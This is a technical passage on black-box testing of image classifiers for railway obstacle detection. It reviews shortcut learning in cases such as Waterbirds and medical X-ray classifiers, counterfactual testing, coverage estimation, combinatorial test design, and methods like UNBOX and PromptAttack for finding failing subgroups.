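In a test set of 2,000 obstacles, this detector would miss 89, and 70 of those would be among the 100 obstacles without a shadow. Someone who compared the 89 images might notice that most of the missed obstacles have no shadow. An ordinary test set can therefore reveal an unsuspected shortcut if it contains enough exceptions to the correlation and somebody examines the failures.

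If every obstacle in the test set casts a shadow, the results cannot show whether the detector relies on shadows or on shapes, as with the stars and moons in Geirhos and colleagues' example. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) warns that the same problem can mislead developers who choose between versions of a network by their accuracy on images from the same pool as the training data.

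Researchers often study spurious correlations with Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. Its training set has 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water, but only 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained an ordinary network on these images. It classified 93.6 per cent of the test images correctly, but only 74.9 per cent in the worst of the four groups. When they left the 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds out of the training data, accuracy in the worst group fell to 33.4 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

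Large general-purpose models that weren't trained on Waterbirds also did badly in their worst group. CLIP got 31.5 per cent right, SAM 3 got 38.0 per cent, and Qwen3-VL got 70.6 per cent even though it was told to ignore the background. These figures alone don't prove that the models relied on the background. CLIP was right on only 60.0 per cent of all images, so it may simply be poor at telling the two kinds of bird apart.

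### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained pneumonia classifiers on images from NIH and Mount Sinai and kept the Indiana images for testing. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

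A pneumonia classifier trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, so the hospital was a strong predictor of the diagnosis. Ranking images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images.

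Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients to find out whether the classifiers exploited this difference. Half of each set came from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and 5 per cent of the patients in each set had pneumonia. When the disease was equally common at both sources, the classifier scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it affected 9.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1 per cent of the NIH patients, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The classifier with the higher internal score therefore seemed to do worse elsewhere. The rise in the internal score is much more certain than the fall in the Indiana score, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

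The outside data from Indiana exposed the fault, but the internal results already gave reason to suspect it. The classifier scored 0.931 on the mixture, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when Zech and colleagues tested them separately. A classifier that judged only the lungs would have no obvious reason to do so much better on the mixture. A black-box tester could have seen this without any outside images, but only by thinking to split the results by hospital.

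Researchers needed other methods to find out how a network could recognise the source hospital. Activation maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, though most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished emergency-department images from ward images with no errors in 6,254. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later inspected the images.

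### COVID-19 classifiers and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a classifier from similar data. They took 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from the NIH collection of 112,120 images. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore separated positive from negative images perfectly.

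On X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain, the classifier lost half of its performance. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the others also produced a large drop, even though both the positive and the negative Spanish images came from one region. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations, but simpler networks did no better, and counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it did not help either.

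The outside data showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cue. To find it, the researchers used saliency maps, which use a network's internals to mark influential pixels. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left-right markers and also highlighted the edges of the image. The team also trained a generator to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The generator learned from the X-rays without using the classifier's weights, and it altered the markers and the edges as well as the lungs.

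A black-box test then confirmed the suspicion. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with the effects of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers multiplied the classifier's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive image. None of the random swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more.

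Outside data can also fail to expose a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so a classifier that relied on either could keep some of its performance at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues give the further example of the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that recognises the tube may do well at every hospital, but it would miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. Railways could create the same problem by staging their tests with the same model of dummy, because a detector that recognised the dummy's metal stand would pass the test on every line.

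### Networks with equal scores and different faults

In the medical cases, using the shortcut improved performance on the data. A network can also learn a shortcut by chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Those networks may behave very differently on data from other sources. Training starts from random weights, and changing the random seed can be enough to change which shortcut the network learns.

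D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on tasks involving photographs, medical images, language and health records. They varied only arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, that left the ordinary test score unchanged. In every field, they found networks with equal ordinary scores that performed differently on stress tests. Unsuitable data alone would not explain these differences, because it should have given all the networks much the same defects.

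Doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, sometimes because of information that is not in the picture. The skin cancer classifier with the best score on such images therefore has to use the ink, and retraining it with another seed will not help. By contrast, when a training procedure is merely underspecified, a sound network with an equally good score may exist, but the supplier cannot identify it by that score.

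The stress tests were all black-box tests, so they exposed the divergence without requiring access to the weights. Some gave separate results for each subgroup, some used noisy images or images collected in a different way, and some compared copies of an input that differed in one respect. However, somebody had to choose each test with a possible weakness in mind.

A supplier could look for unsuspected weaknesses by training ten detectors with different seeds and examining the track images on which they disagree. If three of them miss the people who cast no shadow, images of those people will be among the disagreements. A shortcut that all ten share, like the ink, would cause no disagreement. A railway that has bought one finished detector cannot use this method.

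### Testing a suspected cue

A tester who suspects that the detector relies on shadows can start by comparing error rates. The detector misses 70 per cent of the obstacles without a shadow and 1 per cent of those with one. But the pictures without shadows were probably taken under cloud or at dusk, so the dull light could also explain the difference.

Counterfactual images separate the two explanations. The tester takes n photographs of obstacles with shadows, erases only the shadow in a copy of each, and runs the detector on both. The effect of the cue on the miss rate is

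E = (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ′ − mᵢ), summed over i from 1 to n

where mᵢ is 1 if the detector misses the obstacle in the original photograph i and 0 if it finds it, and mᵢ′ is the same for the edited copy. The light, the clothes and the distance are identical within each pair, so they cannot cause the difference.

Suppose the detector misses 2 obstacles in 200 originals and 138 in the edited copies. The effect is 136/200, or 68 percentage points. Its uncertainty depends mainly on the pairs in which the result changed. If b obstacles disappear only after the edit and c only before it, the standard error is

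√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 137 and c = 1, the standard error is 3.4 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 61 to 75 points. The tester can also paste shadows onto empty track. If the detector then reports obstacles, the shadow alone is enough to trigger it.

When the detector returns probabilities, the tester can average the change in the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as DeGrave and colleagues did. This measure can reveal a dependence before it causes a miss. If erasing the shadow lowers the obstacle probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the alarm still sounds at a threshold of 0.5, but the log odds have fallen from 4.6 to 2.2. Adding fog could then push the probability below the threshold.

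### How an edited image can mislead

Erasing a shadow may leave a smudge that the detector reacts to. The tester therefore needs a control edit, such as erasing a patch of gravel of the same size. If the control adds 10 misses in the 200 photographs, or 5 points, the tester can attribute about 63 of the 68 points to the shadow. The control matters because even random edits can have large effects, as with the four random swaps that changed the COVID-19 classifier's odds more than a millionfold. The control should be close to the obstacle, because a smudge beside someone's feet disturbs their outline more than one ten metres away.

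The edit may also remove part of the object, for example dark shoes that blend into the shadow. Swapping backgrounds carries a similar risk. To train more robust classifiers, Roder and Schweighofer have a second network cut out the foreground, fill the hole with artificial background and paste the foreground onto another picture. A tester could use the same edit to check whether a classifier depends on the background, but a rough cut would include some of the old background.

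Editing one cue at a time can also miss a dependence. Suppose the detector reports a person if it finds either a shadow or an orange vest. In a photograph with both, erasing only the shadow or recolouring only the vest has no effect, because the other cue remains. The fault shows only when both cues are removed. Ten suspected cues can be combined in 1,023 ways, so testers will not try them all on real photographs.

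Comparing each photo with its edited copy can establish that the detector depends on the shadow, but not how often it misses people on cloudy days, because a person in bright sunshine without a shadow is an impossible scene. To measure that miss rate, the tester has to photograph people under cloud.

### UNBOX: a search in words

The methods described so far need either a suspected cue or images that happen to break the correlation. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for the cue using only a classifier's output probabilities. The program searches for a short description of a picture that the classifier gives a high probability of belonging to a chosen category.

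The search starts with a prompt such as "a picture of a bird". An image generator turns the prompt into a picture, and the classifier returns its probability s for the chosen category. The program compares this value with a running average of the earlier ones:

T = sₜ − s̄ₜ₋₁

The last change helped if T is clearly positive and did harm if T is clearly negative. The program also measures how far s is from a target value, then turns both results into stock phrases, for instance that confidence has improved and only small changes are needed. One language model uses these phrases to suggest a change to the prompt. Another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words, and the cycle repeats.

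Without a memory, the search tended to repeat itself or discard useful ideas. UNBOX therefore keeps the last ten prompts, the suggestions made for them, and all high-scoring prompts. It also splits the successful prompts into single words, generates a picture from each word, and keeps the five words with the highest probabilities. A search ends after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the classifier chooses the category for ten pictures in a row. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a full 1,000-round search takes about four hours per category.

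To find spurious cues, UNBOX also has a model that can describe images list five details of each high-scoring picture, then counts which details come up most often. On Waterbirds, the most common details included "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds, although nobody had told the program to look at backgrounds.

Carnemolla and colleagues checked the words by using them to repair the classifier. Another model sorted the training images into groups by how well they matched the words, and the team retrained the classifier to do well on the group where it performed worst. They did this for Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of portraits in which blond hair is a common test category and blond men are rare. DEXTER, an earlier method from largely the same team, finds its words using the classifier's weights, and LADDER uses the training images.

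| Method | Information used to find the groups | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| DEXTER | Weights | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| LADDER | Training images | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| Robust training with known groups | Correct group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

UNBOX came within two percentage points of DEXTER on both collections. This is good evidence that a tester can find a cue that matters from outputs alone, but the percentages measure the retrained classifiers, not how often the search finds a shortcut. The retraining also needed the training images, which a black-box tester does not have. Small gaps in the table mean little, because Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9 per cent from standard training on Waterbirds, 12 points more than the table shows.

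The cue in Waterbirds is also easy to put into words. Carnemolla and colleagues report that UNBOX has trouble when a classifier relies on textures, fine colour patterns or local shapes. One search failed on the howler monkey, which many training pictures show in front of dense leaves. Changing a few words had little effect on the probability, so the program had nothing to guide it. The trace of a particular camera lens would be at least as hard to describe.

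On the railway, a search for the category "obstacle" might start with "a picture of a railway track" and end with "man", "sunny" and "vest". An engineer would still have to judge that "man" is a valid sign of an obstacle and "vest" is not. UNBOX needs a detector that returns probabilities, as does the step-by-step search through fog and brightness described earlier.

### Changing one visual feature at a time

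*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a tool that searches with visual features instead of words. Detect uses an image generator with 9,088 internal controls, each of which mainly changes one property of the picture, such as eyebrow shape or lighting. It generates a random face and runs the classifier on it to predict whether the person is wearing glasses. It then estimates how strongly each control affects the prediction and keeps the most influential ones.

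Next, Detect moves each of these controls by a fixed amount in the direction that should make the classifier less confident. If the classifier's raw score falls by more than 40 per cent, a model that can interpret images receives the original, the changed picture and a map of the differences. It judges whether the change concerns the glasses. Detect repeats this for several faces and takes a majority vote. Chen and colleagues call a feature spurious if changing it never alters the correct label but can shift the score by more than a set threshold τ:

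|F(x′) − F(x)| > τ

Here x and x′ are two pictures that differ only in that feature, and F is the classifier's score for the category.

The researchers compared two classifiers that were almost equally accurate at recognising glasses: a ResNet that they had trained in full (99.70 per cent) and SWAG, which kept most of its weights from earlier training (99.17 per cent). They generated pictures from 88 random starting points. Among the altered pictures that counted as influential, the change had nothing to do with glasses in 86 of 415 for the ResNet (21 per cent) and 113 of 168 for SWAG (67 per cent). The ResNet reacted to details such as eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG reacted more to face width and lighting, none of which could be seen from ordinary accuracy.

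These results do not come from a black-box test, because Chen and colleagues used the classifier's gradients, which require its weights, to choose the controls. They also tried a version that needs only outputs. It moves each of the 9,088 controls a little and measures

(F(s + Δe) − F(s)) / Δ

where s stands for the settings of all the controls, e selects one of them, and Δ is the size of the step. In a trial with 50 faces, this took 140 seconds instead of 6, and the features it selected lowered the classifier's score by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.58. Both averages varied a lot between pictures, but the difference suggests that black-box testers would pay a high price for doing without the weights here.

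The classifier may still give the right answer after a large fall in the score. Some of the features counted as spurious are also debatable. Frame style, for example, was on the ResNet's list, although it is a property of the glasses. The controls do not separate features perfectly, so adjusting one feature may slightly change another.

On a railway, Detect's success would depend heavily on the generator's training data. A generator trained only on footage of staff in orange vests might have no control that produces a grey coat, and Detect could not then find the shortcut. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by starting with generators trained on large, varied collections, which they then adapt with a few thousand images from the task.

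### Positive and negative results

Counterfactual pairs with a good control can prove that a detector depends on a cue in images like those tested, but not that the dependence matters in service. In the shadow example, the dependence lowers performance by 3.5 percentage points on the sunny line and 35 on the cloudy one, so the railway needs to know how often obstacles cast no shadow. A word on UNBOX's list is weaker evidence than a set of pairs. If the list includes "sunny", the tester can erase shadows from images to check whether the detector depends on them.

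A drop in performance on outside data is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the new images may be harder or labeled by a different standard. At Mount Sinai, for example, an image counted as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other sources used. The experiment with equal and unequal disease rates provides much stronger evidence than the drop alone that the pneumonia classifiers used a shortcut.

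A negative result for a named cue can be fairly informative. If erasing the shadow changes the answer in none of 300 independent pairs, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 1 per cent for how often it would do so in similar pictures. The result applies only to shadows, and the detector may still rely on another cue that makes the shadow unnecessary.

COVID-19 research shows that ruling out known spurious cues does little to rule out others. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", networks that each test a collection of X-rays for one cue. If a detective can tell positive images from negative ones, a classifier could learn to use the same cue. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals.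 Those three collections could still contain other spurious cues. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the researchers reduced large age differences between patient groups, removed artefacts from low-resolution files, and cropped the images to the lungs. The networks still learned to recognise where the images came from, and the researchers could only guess how.

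A search for unsuspected correlations is even harder to interpret when it finds nothing, because nobody knows what share of existing shortcuts it would find. If an UNBOX run finds no shortcuts, an assessor can be somewhat more confident that the detector does not rely heavily on a cue that is easy to name. The run gives almost no evidence about whether the detector relies on scanner traces, compression or fine textures.

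### A comparison that would settle it

Measuring that share would take a blind trial with known answers. One group would train perhaps a hundred detectors and plant a shortcut in most of them. The shortcuts should range from orange vests to a faint camera pattern, and should include pairs of cues that can replace each other. They should also be new, since language models may have read about the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Other teams would then each have the same amount of time to look for the shortcuts. Some would have only the outputs, some would also have the weights, and some the training images.

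The organisers would count how many shortcuts each team found and how often it reported one in a detector that had none. They would accept a finding only if the detector's miss rate rose on new photographs without the cue. If the teams with only the outputs found every one of 59 planted shortcuts, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that the teams' method finds at least 95 per cent of shortcuts of that kind. If the teams found the vest shortcuts but missed the camera-pattern ones, a railway would know that it needs the weights or the training images to look for faults like the camera patterns.

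Neither the UNBOX team nor the Detect team ran such a trial. Carnemolla and colleagues used collections whose spurious cues were already well known, and Chen and colleagues had no independent list of the cues their classifiers used. Even a good trial would be limited, because people would choose the planted cues, and natural ones may be stranger. The organisers could reduce this limitation by adding classifiers with known faults that nobody planted, such as the COVID-19 classifier that relied on left-right markers.

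## Can rare cases be covered, and can coverage be measured?

A detector that relies on shadows misses so many obstacles that its total miss rate gives at least a hint of the fault, but a failure in only one rare situation barely changes that rate. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the obstacles a train meets is a person lying across the rails in snow at dusk, and the detector misses all of them. About 37 of the 367,702 obstacle images in the Bremen calculation would show such a person. Missing all 37 would raise the total miss rate by 0.0001 (for example, from 0.0400 to 0.0401), a tenth of the margin of error in that calculation.

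Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours and a person lying in snow at dusk once in ten million hours. If its detector works alone and always misses such people, it causes 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so this one subgroup uses up the whole tolerable hazard rate.

A tester can treat the subgroup as a separate small test. If the detector finds the person in all of 74 independent images, the same calculation as for a whole test without a miss shows with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate on this subgroup is below 4 per cent. A random sample would need about 740,000 obstacle images to include 74 from the subgroup. The Bremen set has 37, so the upper limit would be 7.8 per cent even if the detector found the person in every one.

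Testers can feasibly stage 74 encounters with a dummy in the snow, provided they have thought of that subgroup. Testing 1,000 subgroups separately would take 74,000 encounters. Some cases may also be missing from the data. A case that occurs in one in a million images has a 0.69 probability of not appearing in any of the 367,702 images.

### Estimating how much a sample has missed

A tester can't list the kinds of input that are missing from a sample, but can estimate how often they occur. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next input is of an unseen kind is

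U ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of inputs and f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once among them. To see why, imagine taking one image out of the collection and asking whether the remaining images include another of its kind. For f₁ of the n images they don't, so each of those images would have been a surprise if it had come last.

Suppose a tester records 2,000 random encounters, sorts them by weather, light, clothing and posture, and finds 60 combinations that occur only once. The estimated probability that the next encounter will be a new combination is 60/2,000, or 3 per cent.

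In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to a fuzzer, a program that generates random inputs to make other software crash. In twelve hours of testing an image-decoding library, the fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs. 447 paths through the code had come up only once, which gave an estimate that about 7 in a million further inputs would take a new path. After 24 hours the estimate was 0.8 in a million. Because the library had not crashed, a crash could come only from a new path, so Böhme used the estimate as an upper bound on the probability that the next input would cause one.

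Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend the estimate as a conservative bound for deciding when to release software, because it is slightly too high on average. But in their simulation with 20 equally common defects, the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53 per cent of samples with 25 reports and 89 per cent with 100, so it is not an upper confidence limit.

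To get a confidence limit, an assessor can fix the list of known kinds and then draw a fresh random batch of encounters. If 60 of 2,000 are of kinds not on the list, the exact binomial method gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 3.7 per cent for the share of encounters that are of unlisted kinds.

### The result depends on how testers define a kind

If the tester sorts the 2,000 encounters only by five types of weather, each type probably occurs many times, so f₁ and the estimate are both zero. If the tester treats every encounter as unique, f₁ is 2,000 and the estimate is 100 per cent. The formula gives no basis for choosing between these definitions.

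Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this effect in recordings from body-worn motion sensors. They measured the poorly covered share of the data, meaning the share in kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding sensor tilt raised this to 44, and adding movement intensity raised it to 78. The poorly covered share rose with each step. When another set of recordings was divided still more finely, about 95 per cent of the data fell into kinds with fewer than five examples.

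The researchers found the same 95 per cent in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and concluded that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use. The matching figures are weak evidence for this, because the researchers chose how finely to divide the sensor data. They also calculated the figures from observed frequencies, which assign no probability to kinds of case that never appeared, so the figures show only how thinly the observed kinds were covered.

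Ideally, each kind would be a group of images that the network treats alike. Peleska and colleagues look for such groups in the network's layers, but a black-box tester has to use groups that make sense to people. One alternative is to sort only the misses. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas count each distinct defect as a kind, so the tester needs no list of conditions, though someone still has to decide which misses share a cause. If a test of 2,000 encounters produces seven misses, and three of them have causes that occur only once, the estimated probability of meeting a new cause in the next encounter is 3/2,000, or 0.15 per cent.

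How the tester collects images matters as much as how they are sorted. With video, 500 frames from one encounter put 500 images into the same kind, so almost no kind occurs exactly once and the estimate falls to near zero even if many kinds remain unseen. Staged images cause a different error. Böhme points out that his results hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, an estimate from staged encounters gives the chance that the staging team will produce something new, and is weak evidence of what will appear on the line.

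### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers can also start from the operational design domain and check which of its conditions the test set covers. If experts describe each encounter by weather, light, location, clothing, posture and distance, with five possible values for each factor, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Testing each combination with 74 images would take more than 1.1 million images.

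Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of only two or three conditions at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in a set of tests. For t = 2, six conditions with five values each form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 375 combinations to cover. Each test covers 15 of them, so the tester needs at least 25 tests.

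Twenty-five are in fact enough. Number the five values of each condition from 0 to 4, choose any value a for the first condition and b for the second, and set the six conditions to

a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

replacing each result by its remainder after division by 5. For a = 3 and b = 4 this gives 3, 4, 2, 1, 0, 4. Any two of the six numbers determine a and b, so the 25 choices of a and b produce every pair of values exactly once. Such a table is an orthogonal array, a type of test plan that *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) reviews.

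| Conditions combined | Possible combinations | Covered by the 25 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 375 | 375 (100%) |
| Three | 2,500 | 500 (20%) |
| Four | 9,375 | 375 (4%) |
| All six | 15,625 | 25 (0.16%) |

A person lying across the rails in snow at dusk combines three conditions. If the tester numbers the values at random, a plan that covers every pair has only a 1 in 5 chance of including this case. Covering every combination of three would take at least 125 tests. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) point to crashes caused by combinations of several conditions, including one where a camera failed to recognise a white truck. They also argue that tests which run every part of the code, as aviation requires, reveal little about how a neural network responds to rare inputs.

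A detector can pass tests with full coverage and still be unreliable under the covered conditions. If it misses half of all people lying down in snow, it has an even chance of passing a single test of that combination. Testers must also divide continuous conditions into a few values, so tests at 150 and 900 metres' visibility may both count as "fog". Training data that covers conditions evenly does not ensure good performance either. In a pilot study, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (*Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, 2025) found that skewed data could raise or lower performance, and that adding data did not always remove the effect.

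### PromptAttack

A railway can stage 125 encounters, but it can hardly stage the thousands needed to cover larger combinations several times each. PromptAttack, the method in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023), therefore uses a text-to-image model, which produces pictures from written descriptions.

Their definition of a systematic error allows for images that nobody could classify. For a subgroup z, they calculate

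R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z)

R_f(z) is the classifier's average loss on the subgroup, which is high when the classifier gives the correct labels low probabilities. R_B(z) is the loss that even the best possible classifier would have. The difference between them is small if fog hides a person completely, because both values are high, and large if the classifier misses a person who is plainly visible. Nobody can measure R_B(z) directly, so the researchers choose subgroups in which the right answer should be obvious and treat R_B(z) as zero. On a railway, this would exclude dense fog and deep twilight, where a detector most needs testing.

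Experts first list the conditions in the operational design domain and the values each can take. Combinatorial testing selects a manageable number of subgroups from the list. A template turns each subgroup into a prompt, such as "a person in a grey coat lying on a railway track, snow, dusk", and the text-to-image model produces 16 pictures from it. The program then ranks the subgroups by the median probability the classifier gives to the correct category. The lowest medians suggest systematic errors. This ranking requires a classifier that returns probabilities, but a tester who gets only labels could rank subgroups by the share of pictures misclassified.

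The median protects the ranking from a few bad pictures. Suppose 3 of 16 pictures show empty track and get an obstacle probability of 0.02, while the other 13 get 0.95. The mean falls to 0.78, but the median stays at 0.95. But the median would also stay at 0.95 if all 16 pictures showed a person and the detector missed three of them, a miss rate of 19 per cent. A railway that wants to find subgroups with miss rates well below half would also have to look at the individual pictures.

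#### Coverage and planted errors

To test coverage, Metzen and colleagues defined 100 subgroups of cars by combining five colours, five backgrounds and four body types, and generated 40,000 pictures. When they named the subgroup in the prompt, every subgroup made up at least 0.5 per cent of the pictures, half of an equal share. When they asked only for "an image of a car", the rarest subgroup made up less than 1 in 10,000 pictures. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, assigned about 89 per cent of the pictures to the subgroup named in the prompt.

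The researchers then planted errors in a classifier that distinguishes cars from trucks. They built it from CLIP and altered its decision rule so that it tended to mistake a car for a truck when the picture combined a particular colour, background and body type. They repeated this with 20 different combinations. With at least 16 pictures per subgroup, the ranking was very close to the ideal, in which the planted subgroup comes first.

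An older version of the image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, worked much better than two newer ones because its pictures followed the prompts more faithfully. Cutting generation to five steps spoiled the image quality but hardly affected the ranking, so crude pictures were often good enough. These results are good evidence that the method can pick out a severe error from a complete list of 100 subgroups. They don't show how many errors it would miss if combinatorial testing left out most of the list, or if the list didn't include the faulty subgroup.

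#### Orange minivans in the snow

The researchers next examined five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They divided minivans into 18,720 subgroups by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. Covering every combination of three conditions took 1,230 of these subgroups (about 7 per cent) and 19,680 pictures.

One of the worst subgroups was a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older network, labelled 25 per cent of these pictures as snowploughs, and ViT-B/16 did so for 300 out of 1,000. Changing only the colour, the size or the background did not mislead ViT-B/16. The researchers suggest that snowploughs are more often orange and more often appear in snow, and that a rear view hides the absence of a plough. Each of these links is a possible shortcut, but the error became frequent only when they were combined,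 so a tester who changed one condition at a time would have missed it.

In a second experiment, with pictures of people, the error rates were as high and the errors were far more offensive. In some subgroups, including elderly African men with long hair, a network labelled up to 25 per cent of the pictures as apes, although it classified most other subgroups correctly.

### Finding failing subgroups in existing images

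Other methods search existing images for hidden stratification, in which one label covers several subgroups and the classifier does much worse on some than on others. The label "person", for example, covers people standing, crouching and lying down, but the labels in a test set rarely record posture.

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, a tool that groups similar misclassified images without using the weights of the network under test. A separate network, trained on ImageNet, extracts features from each misclassified image, and a clustering program groups images with similar features. Engineers then inspect a few images from each group to work out what they have in common. Retraining with these groups improved the tested networks by up to 35 per cent, but that figure does not measure what share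 of the causes of misclassification SAFE found.

Domino, another method from 2022, groups images using CLIP instead and generates a written description of each group. Its developers tested it on classifiers they had trained to make particular errors. Metzen and colleagues object that such training is expensive and doesn't always produce the intended error, so they planted theirs in the decision rule. AdaVision has a person guide the search through LAION-5B, a collection of billions of pictures from the internet. It can search beyond the supplier's test set, but every audit takes a person's time, and the internet may have few pictures of people lying on snowy rails as a train camera would see them.

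Clustering may find groups that don't match any condition an engineer can name. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) avoids this by starting, like PromptAttack, from a list of conditions in the design domain. CLIP labels each existing image with values such as "snow" or "dark clothing", and a search program looks for combinations with high error rates. DebugAgent (2025) works similarly but labels images with a larger, slower model.

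Automatic labels contain errors, so Gannamaneni and colleagues correct the result. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's errors, the true miss rate in snow is

m = (q × m₁ − (1 − p) × m₀) / (p + q − 1)

Here m₁ is the miss rate among images labelled "snow" and m₀ is the rate among the rest. The share of images labelled "snow" that really show snow is p, and the share of the rest that really show no snow is q. With m₁ = 12.4 per cent, m₀ = 1.19 per cent, p = 0.6 and q = 0.99, the true miss rate in snow is 20 per cent. The researchers found that the condition behind this formula does not always hold. CLIP does worse on pedestrians who are poorly lit or partly hidden, and a detector may well miss the same people.

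For very rare cases, wrong labels can far outnumber right ones. Suppose CLIP recognises 90 per cent of people lying in snow at dusk and wrongly attaches this description to 1 per cent of all other images. In the 367,702 Bremen images, it would label 33 correct images and about 3,700 wrong ones. If the detector misses all 33 and 4 per cent of the others, the labelled group has a miss rate of 4.9 per cent. A search through thousands of subgroups would find several differences of that size by chance.

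| Method | Images searched | Source of the description | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Misclassified test images | An engineer inspects each group | The failure already occurs in the data |
| Domino | Labelled test images | Generated automatically | The rare case is in the data |
| AdaVision | Internet pictures | A person guides the search | Suitable pictures exist online |
| Gannamaneni and colleagues | Labelled test images | List of conditions | The rare case is in the data, with accurate automatic labels |
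| PromptAttack | Generated pictures | List of conditions | The generator can draw the rare case |

Real photographs avoid the doubts about generated ones, so these methods are a sensible first step for finding common weaknesses. They are less suited to finding rare subgroups. Even if the Bremen set includes the 37 people lying in snow, they make up only about 1 in 400 of the misses, and a case with a frequency of one in a million probably isn't in the set at all.

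### Are generated pictures valid tests?

A picture generated from the prompt about a person lying on the track may show the person standing, so the result belongs to another subgroup. It may show no person, so that "clear" is the correct answer and the tester wrongly records a miss. It may also show something no camera would record, such as a person with three legs. PromptAttack cannot detect such pictures automatically, and Metzen and colleagues admit that a subgroup made up mostly of them would look like a systematic error.

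Image generators have improved since 2023, but they still produce the same kinds of fault. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), which compares four recent systems, uses a checklist of common faults that includes invented or duplicated objects, implausible light, colours that spread from one object to another, and things the prompt had excluded. The checklist does not show how often each fault occurs. In a railway test, a prompt for a person without an orange vest could produce a person wearing one, which would hide the shortcut the tester was looking for.

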